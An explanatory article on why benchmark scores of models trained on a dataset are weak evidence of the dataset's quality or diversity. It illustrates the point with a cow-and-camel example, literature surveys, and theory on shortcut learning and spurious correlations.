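# Judging a Dataset by the Benchmark Scores of Models Trained on It: Why the Scores Mislead and How Shortcut Learning Inflates Them

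## What it means to judge a dataset by model scores

Researchers who publish a new machine-learning dataset usually want to show that it is good, or more varied than existing datasets. They often use downstream evaluation, which means training a model on the dataset, scoring the model on some task, and treating a high score as evidence about the data. In *Metric Hub*, Becker, Oppelt and colleagues (2026) describe it as common in medical AI to take strong model performance as a sign of good data and weak performance as a sign of bad data, and they consider this a mistake. A score can rise for reasons unrelated to the property that a dataset's creators claim for it. For instance, the model may have learned an accidental cue that gives right answers in both the training data and the test.

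### The comparison, step by step

Suppose a team wants a program that tells cows from camels in photographs. An older dataset for the task has 10,000 labelled pictures from farms and zoos in three countries. The team gathers 10,000 new pictures from forty countries, labels each one "cow" or "camel", and calls the result more diverse. Diversity here means variety along a stated dimension, the country each picture comes from.

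To back the claim, the team trains a model on the new pictures. A model is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training means adjusting them until the program's answers match the labels on a collection of examples, the training set. The team then trains a second model on the older pictures, keeping the model design, the number of pictures and the training procedure the same. Both models label a test set, which contains pictures that neither was trained on. A benchmark is a test set and scoring rule that a whole field uses to compare models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) adds that a benchmark is supposed to represent some task or capability. Suppose the benchmark here has 1,000 pictures, half of them of cows, and the score is the share of correct labels. The model trained on the older pictures gets 88%, and the model trained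 on the new ones gets 95%. Because only the data differed, the team attributes the seven-point gain to the new dataset and writes that it is better and more diverse.

Real comparisons follow the same plan on a much larger scale. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) built a collection of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text for training language models. To choose between ways of cleaning the text, they trained models of 1.71 billion parameters that were identical apart from the data. They trained two models on each version of the data, with different random samples and different random starting points, and compared average scores on a fixed set of benchmarks. In all, they trained over 70 models, which took an estimated 80,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. *SmolLM2* (2025) and *GneissWeb* (2025) use the same design to compare web datasets.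 So does *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which introduces a corpus of openly licensed text and states the inference that, in a controlled setting, "differences in model performance stem primarily from the quality of each dataset".

Half of that inference is sound. If only the data changed, then the data caused the difference in scores, leaving aside luck, which repeated runs help to rule out. The dispute is about whether a higher score also shows that the data are better, which is a stronger claim, or more diverse, which is a different claim altogether.

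### Cues that nobody intended

Cows tend to stand on grass and camels on sand. Suppose every picture in the benchmark shows a cow or a camel, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A model that ignores the animals and answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand would score 95%. The model trained on the new pictures also scored 95%. If those pictures came mostly from travellers' albums, where animals nearly always appear in their usual landscape, the model may well have learned only this rule. The older farm and zoo pictures were full of concrete and straw, so the model trained on them had to rely on features such as humps and horns, and it scored 88%.

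The grass example comes from a real case. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers that seem to recognise cows well but fail when a cow appears somewhere unexpected, such as on a beach. The classifiers rely on a shortcut, which the paper defines as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, where the designers' intended rule would still work. The designers wanted the model to use the animal's shape, so shape is the intended feature.

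The link between grass and the label "cow" is a spurious correlation. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines the term as a correlation between the label and a feature of the input that is irrelevant to solving the task in the intended way. A shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. If the task were to predict habitat, the grass would be relevant and the horns irrelevant.

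The same survey separates correlations that exist in the world from correlations that collectors introduce. Cows live on grass, so even a perfectly representative sample of cow pictures would contain that cue. A photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of one class is an artefact of collecting, and more careful collecting would remove it. To remove the grass cue, collectors would have to deliberately look for cows in unusual places.

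Clever Hans, a horse exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s, tapped out answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof. *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?* (Beran, 2012) recounts that some of the foremost experts on animal behaviour at first thought the skill was real. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes testing the horse with large blinders on. Hans answered correctly in 89% of 56 tests when he could see the questioner and in 6% of 35 tests when he could not, because his cue to stop tapping was a slight upward jerk of the questioner's head.

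Machine-learning researchers use the horse's name for the same effect in models. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) compares two image classifiers that both reached excellent accuracy on the test set of PASCAL VOC 2007, a well-known benchmark. Heatmaps showed which parts of a picture had most influenced each decision. For pictures of horses, one classifier relied on the horse and its rider, while the other relied mainly on a source tag, text on the photograph that happened to be correlated with horses in this collection.

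The usual kind of test set will not expose such a rule. Researchers often randomly split one pool of examples into training and test sets. Testing on such a split is called an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test, because the test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. Accidental patterns in the pool therefore appear in both sets. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that scores then stay high throughout evaluation and overestimate how well the model will generalise.

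The alternative is an out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test, which differs systematically from the training data. On 1,000 pictures of cows on sand and camels on grass, a model that relied on the background would score zero. The model that had learned humps and horns would presumably lose much less accuracy, so the comparison would favor the older dataset.

But an o.o.d. test helps only if the difference in distribution breaks the cue. The cow-and-camel benchmark could use photos from another website, taken with other cameras in other countries, and so count as out-of-distribution for both models, but the shortcut would still work as long as the cows stood on grass. When two datasets with different distributions are compared on one benchmark, the benchmark also cannot be i.i.d. with both, and whichever dataset happens to share more of its incidental features has an advantage.

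### Two meanings of "quality"

Researchers use "dataset quality" in two senses, and the case against model scores differs for each. The term can mean usefulness for training, or it can mean that the data have the properties their makers claim, such as diversity or correct labels. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026), which covers data for training models on problems with checkable answers, calls the gains that follow from training "dynamic utility". It uses "static quality" for properties of the items themselves, such as whether each has an unambiguous answer. Becker and colleagues likewise distinguish the intrinsic quality of data from their fitness for a particular task.

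Usefulness is the older idea in data management. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces it to Wang and Strong, who in 1996 asked data users, rather than database designers, what quality meant to them. The resulting view, summarized as "fitness for use", is that a dataset is good or bad only relative to a use. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) also adopts the phrase. *DataPrep-Bench* (Liang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies this view to language models and explicitly defines quality as training utility, not fluency, cleanliness or diversity.

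Scoring a model trained on a dataset is a sensible way to judge the dataset's usefulness. The score is still only a proxy for usefulness, since passing the benchmark is seldom the purpose of training a model. Liang and colleagues accept the proxy when the benchmark captures the core capabilities of the domain and its makers assemble it independently of the material the training data came from.

Benchmark scores can be poor evidence of a dataset's usefulness because the benchmark may not represent the intended use. *The Common Pile v0.1* provides an example. Models trained on its training mixture, the Comma dataset, beat models trained on FineWeb on MMLU and ARC, two tests of scholarly and scientific knowledge. They did significantly worse on three tests of everyday common sense, including HellaSwag. Personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sports apparently help a great deal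 on HellaSwag, and the Common Pile has little text of that kind. It does have a lot of program code, which none of the benchmarks in that comparison tested. Which dataset is more useful depends on whether one wants a model for chemistry questions, household common sense or programming, so an average over benchmarks can't settle it.

Even a large gap between two datasets can disappear when they are used differently. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) compares two filtered web datasets, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. Models of 8 billion parameters trained on DCLM scored 53.4 on MMLU, against 42.9 for those trained on FineWeb-Edu. The researchers also let a finished model look up passages from each dataset while answering. With this use, FineWeb-Edu led slightly, 75.2 to 74.5. That 0.7-point lead is too small to rely on, but the loss of DCLM's lead of more than ten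 points is large enough to take seriously.

The training recipe also matters. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), which provides reference models for comparing datasets, warns that its results hold under one shared recipe and that the datasets' relative performance could change with a different tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), architecture or optimisation procedure.

Shortcuts can make a dataset less useful only where the benchmark differs from the intended use. If only farmers with green pastures use the cow detector, the grass rule works well for them, and the pictures it was learned from were useful. The rule becomes a problem when someone photographs a cow on a beach. The usefulness objection can therefore be addressed, at least in principle, by building a benchmark that more closely resembles the use.

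Whether existing benchmarks are close enough is a question of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure. The paper reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity. One of its examples is AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

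Penedo and colleagues chose benchmarks on which scores varied little between runs, improved steadily during training and were above chance. These are good reasons to trust that repeating a small experiment will give the same result, but they are unrelated to whether the benchmark resembles anything people will do with the model.

Scores are even weaker evidence for claims about a dataset's properties, and improving the benchmark would not help. A score measures what a model can do after training, and a model could score 95% whether the new pictures came from forty countries or four. The team can check the claim by counting the countries, without training a model.

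The two quantities can also move in opposite directions. Becker and colleagues note that adding more varied patients or rare cases to a medical dataset can lower a model's overall performance while making the model more robust and more useful in the clinic. Anyone who judged diversity by the score would mistake that improvement for a decline.

One defense of using the scores is that if varied data usually produce better models, then a better model is some evidence of varied data. The strength of that evidence depends on how often models improve for other reasons.

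### The objection as Zhao and colleagues state it

*Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It* (Zhao, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about diversity. Of the datasets the paper surveyed, 48.5% came with an evaluation of this kind. Under the heading "Overreliance on downstream evaluation", the paper says that the method may assess the wrong construct, a term from social-science measurement theory for an abstract quality that can only be measured indirectly. The dataset's makers claim diversity but measure model performance. The paper adds that performance may improve because the model has learned shortcuts rather than because the dataset has become more diverse.

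Andrews said in AIhub's *Interview with Jerone Andrews* (2024) that a dataset advertised as more diverse could have introduced additional spurious correlations, and that these could be the reason for the better score. This is what happened with the cows and camels. He added that a larger dataset can bring in both more variety and new spurious correlations, so even a real gain in diversity would not show that diversity had raised the score.

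Zhao and colleagues offer all this as a possibility, in a few sentences supported by a citation of Geirhos and colleagues. They run no experiment in which a score rises while diversity stays the same. The citation also does not fully support the claim. Geirhos and colleagues argue that models pass tests by using rules nobody intended, and they classify those rules by which tests they fail. They discuss what a high score means for a model, whereas the objection concerns the difference between two scores when the training data change.

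Getting from one to the other requires assuming that the new dataset makes some shortcut easier to learn than the old one did, and that the benchmark rewards models for taking it. If both datasets contain the grass cue to the same degree, the shortcut may inflate both scores about equally and leave the comparison between them roughly intact. The numbers in the cow-and-camel example were chosen to produce its result, so we need evidence to know how often real datasets behave like it and how many points the effect adds when they do.

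## Surveys of how dataset papers support their claims

Zhao and colleagues based their objection on a survey of 135 image and text datasets. It is still the closest thing to a count of how often researchers use downstream evaluation to support a claim of diversity. They searched major conferences in computer vision, language processing, machine learning and AI fairness for papers published up to September 2022. A paper qualified if its abstract had a word beginning with "divers" or "bias" and also mentioned a dataset or annotation. After excluding papers that introduced no new data, they selected the datasets at random and coded each by hand. The results therefore describe datasets whose creators claimed diversity or were concerned about bias, and may not hold for machine-learning datasets in general.

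| What the coders found | Share of datasets |
|---|---|
| The makers test a newly proposed model on a downstream task | 48.5% |
| The makers explain why the data need to be diverse | 52.9% |
| The makers describe their quality control | 56.3% |
| The makers give details about annotators, such as training or pay | 36.8% |
| The makers discuss no drawbacks of their collection method | 74.8% |
| The dataset is the paper's main contribution | 40 of 135 |

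The 48.5% may not be the share of papers that use a model's score as evidence of a dataset's diversity. Of the 135 papers, 95 introduced a new model, task or algorithm along with the dataset, and anyone who proposes a new model will report its score. The survey does not separate those papers from papers that present the score as evidence about the data, so the share that argues from a score to diversity could be well below half. Read literally, the figure also leaves out dataset makers who trained an existing model on their data, so it could also be too low.

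The other rows help explain why makers might fall back on a score. A claim of diversity is hard to check if the makers haven't said what kind they mean. The makers of the Dollar Street dataset did. They complained that earlier image collections leaned towards America and Europe, and they employed photographers in 63 countries, which a reader can verify. The makers of several other datasets claim diverse weather, but it is less clear what that means, since one of these datasets, MOTSynth, sorts weather into nine categories and another, JHU-Crowd, into only three. Of 21 datasets that researchers recorded in the real world, 13 came without information on where and when the recording took place and who did it.

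### The measurement framework and the Segment Anything dataset

Zhao and colleagues want dataset makers to treat diversity as a construct, the way social scientists treat intelligence. Makers would first define the kind of diversity they want, then choose indicators, which are observable quantities that stand in for it, and collect data accordingly. Finally, they would check reliability and validity.

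Reliability means that repeating the procedure gives similar results. A team that gathers text from the web could test this by running the same searches again and checking whether the new sample is as varied as the first. Validity means that the indicators capture the concept. Researchers can test it by checking whether different measures of the same concept agree (convergent validity) and whether measures of unrelated concepts are uncorrelated (discriminant validity).

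The paper tries this out on SA-1B, the dataset behind Segment Anything, a Meta model that outlines objects in pictures. SA-1B has 11 million photographs and 1.1 billion masks, each marking the area one object covers. Its makers call it diverse in both geography and objects. The indicators of geographic diversity are the country where each picture was taken and that country's income level. The indicators of object diversity are the size of each mask relative to the picture, the number of masks per picture and the complexity of each mask's shape.

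Complexity is 1 minus the ratio of the mask's area to the area of its convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around the mask. A rectangle scores 0, and a star that fills half of its convex hull scores 0.5.

The country indicator is less reliable. A program picked out place names from each photograph's caption, so a picture taken in Atlanta and captioned "Georgia" could be assigned to the country of Georgia. Country-level labels also hide differences within a country.

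To support their claim about objects, SA-1B's makers compared its masks with those in older datasets, including COCO and Open Images. The distribution of shape complexity was similar, but SA-1B had more variety in mask size and in the number of masks per picture. This comparison is direct evidence about the dataset's contents and doesn't rely on benchmark scores. But software generated the SA-1B masks, so the number per picture may partly reflect how thoroughly the software outlined things rather than how much was in the photographs.

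Zhao and colleagues consider SA-1B's claim to geographic variety under-validated. The makers plotted how many pictures came from each country, but such variety is valuable because objects look different in different parts of the world. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing object labels or masks across regions to see whether they differ in SA-1B, which is a demanding standard. Errors in the captions aside, the plot supports the claim that the pictures come from many countries, but it does not show that someone training a model on SA-1B would get a wider range of houses or stoves.

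SA-1B's documentation doesn't show whether the variety in its photographs was deliberate or just came with having 11 million of them. An outside company supplied the photographs, and the instructions to photographers are not public. SA-1B is still a favourable case, since Zhao and colleagues chose it partly for its clear documentation.

### Later surveys

More recent papers support the complaint about definitions. Nguyen and Ploeger (2025), in *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP*, an opinion paper on data for natural language processing (NLP, the field that builds programs to handle human language), find that researchers rarely say explicitly what they mean by diversity and rarely test the measures they use. In one of their examples, the makers of an evaluation dataset said that it covered a diverse range of text genres, but later critics called it "hardly diverse". *Dataset Diversity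 Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) also notes that papers often leave their definition unclear, and cites similar work on how researchers describe a dataset as representative.

Nguyen and Ploeger borrow a distinction from ecology between richness, the number of species in a habitat, and evenness, how equally the animals are spread across those species. Suppose the new cow and camel pictures come from forty countries, but 9,000 of the 10,000 come from France. The collection is rich but very uneven. Adding another 10,000 pictures can't reduce its richness, but it won't improve evenness if most of them are French too. A maker who says only that the dataset is "diverse" could mean either richness or evenness, so two people can disagree about whether the same data is diverse.

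Nobody appears to have repeated the count of downstream evaluations for image and text datasets. The closest study is *TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025), which examined the documentation of 114 datasets containing human voices, such as speech recordings and videos of people talking. It found evidence of "utility" in the vast majority. A dataset met this criterion if its documentation mentioned any one of task evaluation, tests across datasets, variance or prediction confidence. That is a much looser test than Zhao and colleagues applied, so the higher share doesn't mean that the practice has grown. Alice Xiang of Sony AI is an author of both papers.

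Hutiri and colleagues were not surprised by the result. They point out that researchers often release a dataset to introduce a new technique, which requires an evaluation. This supports the more cautious reading of the 48.5%, because many of the scores would be in the papers whether or not anyone meant them as evidence about the data.

*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label dataset papers from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. The share that described quality assurance rose at several conferences, though CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, had the lowest share throughout. The labels cover what a dataset is for, but not whether its makers treat a model's score as proof of quality.

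Winata and colleagues also found that expert labels can be wrong even after review, which is a reason to be careful with any survey of this sort. Experts labelled 100 papers by hand, and a second expert reviewed each set of labels. When the team rechecked 100 of those labels with the help of a language model, 26% were still wrong. In the survey by Zhao and colleagues, three people independently coded the same three datasets, discussed their differences and then divided up the remaining 132, so most entries rest on one person's reading. Zhao and colleagues asked different questions, so the 26% error rate does not carry over to their survey. Still, their 48.5% is best read as "about half". It can't be an exact share of 135 datasets anyway, since 65 would be 48.1% and 66 would be 48.9%.

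Conference rules give any authors who rely on benchmark scores little reason to stop. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 on how to evaluate language-processing systems, and sorted the criticisms in them into 22 concerns. One concern is "artifact issues", their name for shortcuts, which none of the 80 papers from 2022 to 2024 raised. Researchers were still writing about shortcuts in those years (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* dates from 2024), so its absence must partly reflect which papers the review included.

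The conference checklists are firmer evidence. Dhar and colleagues looked at the checklists that authors fill in for ACL and NeurIPS, leading conferences in language processing and machine learning. The ACL checklist touches on eight of the 22 concerns and the NeurIPS checklist on six. Neither has a question specifically about artifacts or construct validity. An author can complete either one without explaining why a model's accuracy should count as evidence of diverse data.

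These surveys show how common the practice is, but not how often it leads to a wrong conclusion. Zhao and colleagues would have found the same 48.5% whether the better-scoring dataset was truly the more diverse one in nine cases out of ten or in only four. To find the error rate, someone would have to measure the diversity of many pairs of datasets independently of the scores and then check how often the more diverse one had the better score, which none of these surveys did.

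### Choosing benchmarks on which scores move

The surveys also don't record how researchers chose their benchmarks, and that choice can tilt a comparison. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a well-documented example. The researchers wanted a better way to select web text for training language models. The usual method scores each document for quality and keeps the top scorers, which they found tends to produce a rather uniform collection. Their method rates documents on 11 qualities, such as coherence and factual accuracy, combines the ratings into a few uncorrelated scores, and takes the top documents on each of four of these scores.

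To compare methods, they trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They first tracked accuracy on a range of benchmarks during training and kept only the five on which it clearly changed. They reasoned that a model this small, with this little training, could not show progress on the others.

This makes sense as a way of detecting differences. Suppose a benchmark has four options per question and is too hard for any model of this size. Every model will score about 25% by guessing. If a model trained on one dataset scores 25.4% and a model trained on another scores 24.8%, the gap is noise, and averaging it with the other results blurs them. Penedo and colleagues chose their FineWeb benchmarks for similar reasons.

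This selection narrows the range of skills tested. Four of the five remaining benchmarks are HellaSwag, PIQA (a test of physical common sense), and the easy and hard versions of the science test ARC. The fifth is uncertain because it is SIQA, a test of social reasoning, in the main text but SciQ, a test of science questions, in the appendix. If the appendix is right, three of the five benchmarks are about science and none is about social situations. Either way, a dataset that mainly improved a model's programming or long mathematical arguments would get no credit for it.

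The size of the average gain depends a good deal on which benchmarks are included. The new method beat random selection by about three points on average, but more than two-thirds of that gain came from the two versions of ARC. Without them, the average gain would have been about 1.6 points. The HellaSwag score barely rose, from 58.25% to 58.42%. He and colleagues also support their case for diversity by measuring how far apart the selected documents were in meaning. They found these documents more spread out than those selected by the methods they compared against.

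A score may stay flat because the model is too small for the task, as He and colleagues assume, or because the text in the trial run lacked the relevant material. In the second case, a dataset that supplied the missing material might raise the score, but the researchers would have already discarded the benchmark that could show it. Discarding the benchmark also hides benefits that appear only in larger models or after longer training.

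Choosing benchmarks because their scores move may also favour those that contain shortcuts. A small model might learn a simple cue early, such as a word that tends to appear in correct answers, and its score would then rise. He and colleagues do not test whether this happens. If it does, researchers who pick benchmarks for their sensitivity would make their comparisons more vulnerable to the problem that Zhao and colleagues describe.

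## Theory: why a score does not reveal what a dataset contains

Many rules can produce correct answers to the same benchmark items, so what we can infer about a dataset from a score depends on which rules models tend to learn from which data. Most of the theory is about single models, but simple arithmetic extends it to comparisons between datasets.

### Rules that pass the same test

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four nested groups. The first contains every possible rule, including useless ones. The second contains the rules that give right answers on the training data. Some of these overfit, meaning they fail on new examples because they depend on chance features of the training examples. The third contains the rules that also pass an i.i.d. test, including shortcuts. The fourth contains the intended rule, which also works on o.o.d. tests.

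In their example, a program must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller. Answering "star" whenever a picture contains a white pixel is useless, since both shapes are white. But at least three rules work on both the training pictures and an i.i.d. test: looking at the shape, counting the white pixels, and checking the location.

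Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple three-layer network that classified objects by their location in the picture, where people would go by shape. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than random guessing once the layout changed. Nothing in the training pictures could have indicated that the network's designers cared about shape. A different network might have learned a different rule from the same pictures. For example, a convolutional network could not have used location, because it applies the same small filters all over a picture.

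A model that counts pixels would fail an out-of-distribution test that varied the size of the shapes, but a model that relies on location would still pass.

A second training set, in which stars and moons can appear anywhere, would be more diverse in location, and a network trained on it would have to use shape or size. On a benchmark with the original layout, both networks could score 100%, so the scores would not show which dataset was more diverse. They would not favour the narrower dataset either. That would require its shortcut to be more accurate on the benchmark than the intended rule, which is impossible when the intended rule is always right.

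### When a shortcut raises the score

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose two datasets, A and B, contain pictures with two equally common labels. The intended feature gives the right label 80% of the time on any data, because some pictures are blurred or ambiguous. The pictures also contain an accidental cue, which matches the label 95% of the time in B, a narrow dataset, and 50% of the time, which is chance, in A, a varied one. The model trained on B uses only the cue, and the model trained on A uses only the intended feature.

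| Cue in the training data | Cue in the benchmark | Model's score | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive (dataset B) | Matches 95% of labels | 95% | The shortcut inflates the score |
| Predictive (dataset B) | Uninformative | 50% | The benchmark exposes the shortcut |
| Uninformative (dataset A) | Matches 95% of labels | 80% | The model learned the intended feature but loses to B's model |
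| Uninformative (dataset A) | Uninformative | 80% | The score reflects the intended feature |

Someone who used only the benchmark that contains the cue would conclude that B was better by 15 points, while someone who used only the other benchmark would conclude that A was better by 30.

The condition for inflation follows from a short formula. Call the accuracy of the intended feature on the benchmark p, and the share of benchmark items on which the cue matches the label q. Suppose a model decides by the cue on a randomly chosen fraction w of the items and by the intended feature on the rest. Its score is wq + (1 − w)p, which equals p + w(q − p). If the model trained on A has a fraction w_A and the model trained on B has a fraction w_B, then B's lead is

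(w_B − w_A) × (q − p).

A shortcut therefore gives B an unearned lead when B's model relies on the cue more than A's model does and the cue predicts the benchmark labels better than the intended feature does. B's model can learn the cue only if it is predictive in B. In the illustration, the lead is 1 × (0.95 − 0.80), or 15 points. If B's model used the cue on only half the items, the lead would be 7.5 points. If both models relied on the cue equally, there would be no lead.

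A shortcut raises the score only if q exceeds p, a condition that is easy to overlook. If the cue matched 70% of the benchmark labels, B's model would still be using a shortcut, but it would score ten points below A's. Zhao and colleagues' explanation for a misleading rise, that the model learned shortcuts, therefore works only for cues that match more of the benchmark labels than the intended feature does. Hard benchmarks are the most vulnerable to this inflation. If a model that relies on the intended feature can get 60%, many cues could beat it, but if it can get 98%, very few could, and none could add more than two points.

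A model trained for accuracy should use a cue that is stronger than the intended feature. If the two err independently in dataset B, they will disagree on 23% of the pictures. Only the cue will be right on 19% of the pictures, and only the intended feature on 4%. Even a model that had learned both would be most accurate if it always followed the cue, scoring 95%.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use the term "structural failure" for cases where the most accurate model on the training distribution has to use a spurious feature. One example is a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink may carry information that the rest of the picture lacks, in which case a program that ignored it would score lower on such pictures.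 But the ink would be missing if the program examined patients before a doctor did.

*Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a set of images for testing spurious correlations, describes a real out-of-distribution test that leaves a cue in place. In this satellite-image benchmark, the labels are distributed differently in Africa than elsewhere. The test images come from later years than the training images, but the link between region and label is not reversed, so a model that had learned to use the region could still score better by using it.

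A higher score on familiar data sometimes goes with a lower score on changed data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes experiments on handwritten digits whose colour was correlated with the label. When few of the training labels were wrong, models that did better on the training distribution also did better on a test with a weaker colour cue. With more wrong labels, the relationship reversed. The same reversal appeared in satellite images with wrong labels, but not when training stopped before the model had fitted all the wrong labels. So with the same noisy data, the score could be a good or a bad guide to performance on changed data, depending on when training stopped.

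### Why training finds shortcuts

The illustration assumed that a model trained on B would use the cue. One reason to expect this is that classifiers learn discriminatively, meaning they learn to tell categories apart and do not need a full description of any category. Geirhos and colleagues point out that any feature that separates the categories in the dataset is enough for this. For example, standard networks rely so much on texture that they label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. The usual loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, also tends to make a network stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

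Another reason is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as simpler when a boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the labels using that feature. For example, one cut at zero is enough when the feature is negative for every item with one label and positive for every item with the other. If the labels alternate in seven bands along the number line, separating them takes six cuts.

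Shah and colleagues proved that when a small network is trained on two features, either of which is enough to predict every label, it learns to rely almost entirely on the simpler one. Its weight on the simpler feature is larger by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs.

They found the same with larger networks. They joined a picture of a handwritten 0 to every picture of a car, and a 1 to every picture of a truck, so either half was enough to identify the label. Four standard image networks used only the digit. Shuffling the vehicles among the pictures did not change the networks' predictions, even though GoogLeNet, one of the four, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

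In another experiment the simple feature was right 95% of the time and several complex features were right 100% of the time. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95%. When the team removed that feature, the same networks learned the complex features and scored 100%.

That last result does not fit easily with the argument that shortcuts inflate scores. The shortcut lowered the networks' scores on their own i.i.d. test by five points, so a dataset without the simple feature would have produced a higher score. Simplicity bias explains why models use cues that they would do better to ignore, but those cues lower the score. The cues that best predict the benchmark labels inflate it, and a model might learn them without any bias towards simplicity.

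A cue's simplicity still affects inflation when data are limited, because p is the accuracy that a model actually reaches with the intended feature. A perfect observer might recognise 99% of cows by their shape, while a network trained on 10,000 pictures manages only 80%. An easily learned cue then needs to be more than 80% accurate, rather than more than 99%, to inflate the score.

#### How easy a cue must be

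In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a model can extract it. They generated data with a core feature that predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and a less reliable shortcut feature. When they amplified the shortcut feature enough in the input, networks relied on it more than on the core feature.

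They repeated the test with pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, whose colours indicated the label. ResNet-18, a standard image network, tended to rely on the larger object's colour even when it was the less reliable guide to the label. Backgrounds usually fill more of a photograph than animals do, which may help explain why models use features such as grass to classify animals.

For a linear model, which predicts by adding up weighted inputs, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives an explicit condition. The model favours the cue when

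(strength of the cue) × (2α − 1) > (strength of the core feature),

where α is the share of training items on which the cue matches the label. Strength means how large the feature is in the input, and the core feature is always right in this setting. With α at 95%, as in dataset B, the factor is 0.9, so a cue about 1.12 times as strong as the core feature wins. With α at 50%, as in dataset A, the factor is zero, and no cue wins however strong it is. The condition supports the idea that varied data can keep a model from learning a shortcut, at least in this simple case.

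#### Whether training recovers

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed how a small network learns over time. The network uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting parameters a little after each batch of examples. The right label in their task depends on whether two inputs are the same or different, so neither input alone predicts it. A third input, the cue, matches the label in all but a small share of the training examples.

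They proved that the network learns the cue first, and exponentially fast. It soon classifies most examples correctly and confidently. These examples then cause almost no further adjustment, so the network barely learns the intended feature. As the number of inputs increases, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue holds and 0% on those where it does not. This happens even with roughly enough data to learn the intended rule if the cue were absent.

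The proof applies only when counterexamples, the training examples that contradict the cue, become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. When LaBonte and Muthukumar ran simulations with a fixed and large enough share of counterexamples, the network eventually learned the intended rule but also kept the cue.

Their simplified calculation for a single neuron suggests that the intended feature grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the share of counterexamples. The rate is about 0.28 with 5% counterexamples and about 0.09 with 1%, so with 1% the intended feature needs roughly three times as long to overtake the cue. Scores taken early and late in training could therefore reflect different rules learned from the same dataset.

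*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes a mechanism for such a recovery. Once a model has fully learned the shortcut, examples that fit the shortcut change the model little. The counterexamples then account for a larger share of what it learns, which can be enough for a capable model to overcome its simplicity bias.

Shortcut learning may also be partly due to the training method. *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* (2023) studies a linear task in which a stable feature completely determines the label, so a model does not need the shortcut. Standard training still produces models that depend more on the shortcut than on the stable feature, because it favours the boundary with the largest margin (the distance to the nearest examples). Models that gave all examples the same margin used only the stable feature.

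*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) replaces a network's standard activation function, which transforms the signals inside the network, with one learned for each dataset. It identifies tasks on which the standard function's bias toward simple rules is a handicap. If changing the margins or the activation function changes the rule that a model learns, then a score reflects both the data and the training method.

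### How cues get into the data and stay there

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) defines a competency problem as one in which no single feature, such as the presence of a word, gives any information about the label. The word "amazing" often appears in positive film reviews, but a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone, since the review might say that the film was far from amazing. The paper treats language tasks as competency problems, so it considers every correlation between a single word and a label spurious.

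They then show how a small bias in collecting data creates such correlations. Suppose that "amazing" would appear equally often in positive and negative reviews in an ideal collection. Whenever a collector comes across a negative review that contains the word, he discards it with probability r and draws another. For every 100 positive reviews with the word, the collection will have 100(1 − r) negative ones. The share of reviews with "amazing" that are positive is therefore

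1 / (2 − r).

With no bias, 50% of the reviews that contain "amazing" are positive. The share rises to 67% if the collector discards half of the negative reviews that contain the word, and to 91% if he discards nine in ten. Gardner and colleagues consider this process a reasonable approximation of the result of real data collection, though they do not think that people literally collect data this way.

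The formula does not depend on dataset size, so gathering ten times as many reviews in the same way leaves the cue just as strong. An i.i.d. test set will contain the cue too, as in the first row of the table.

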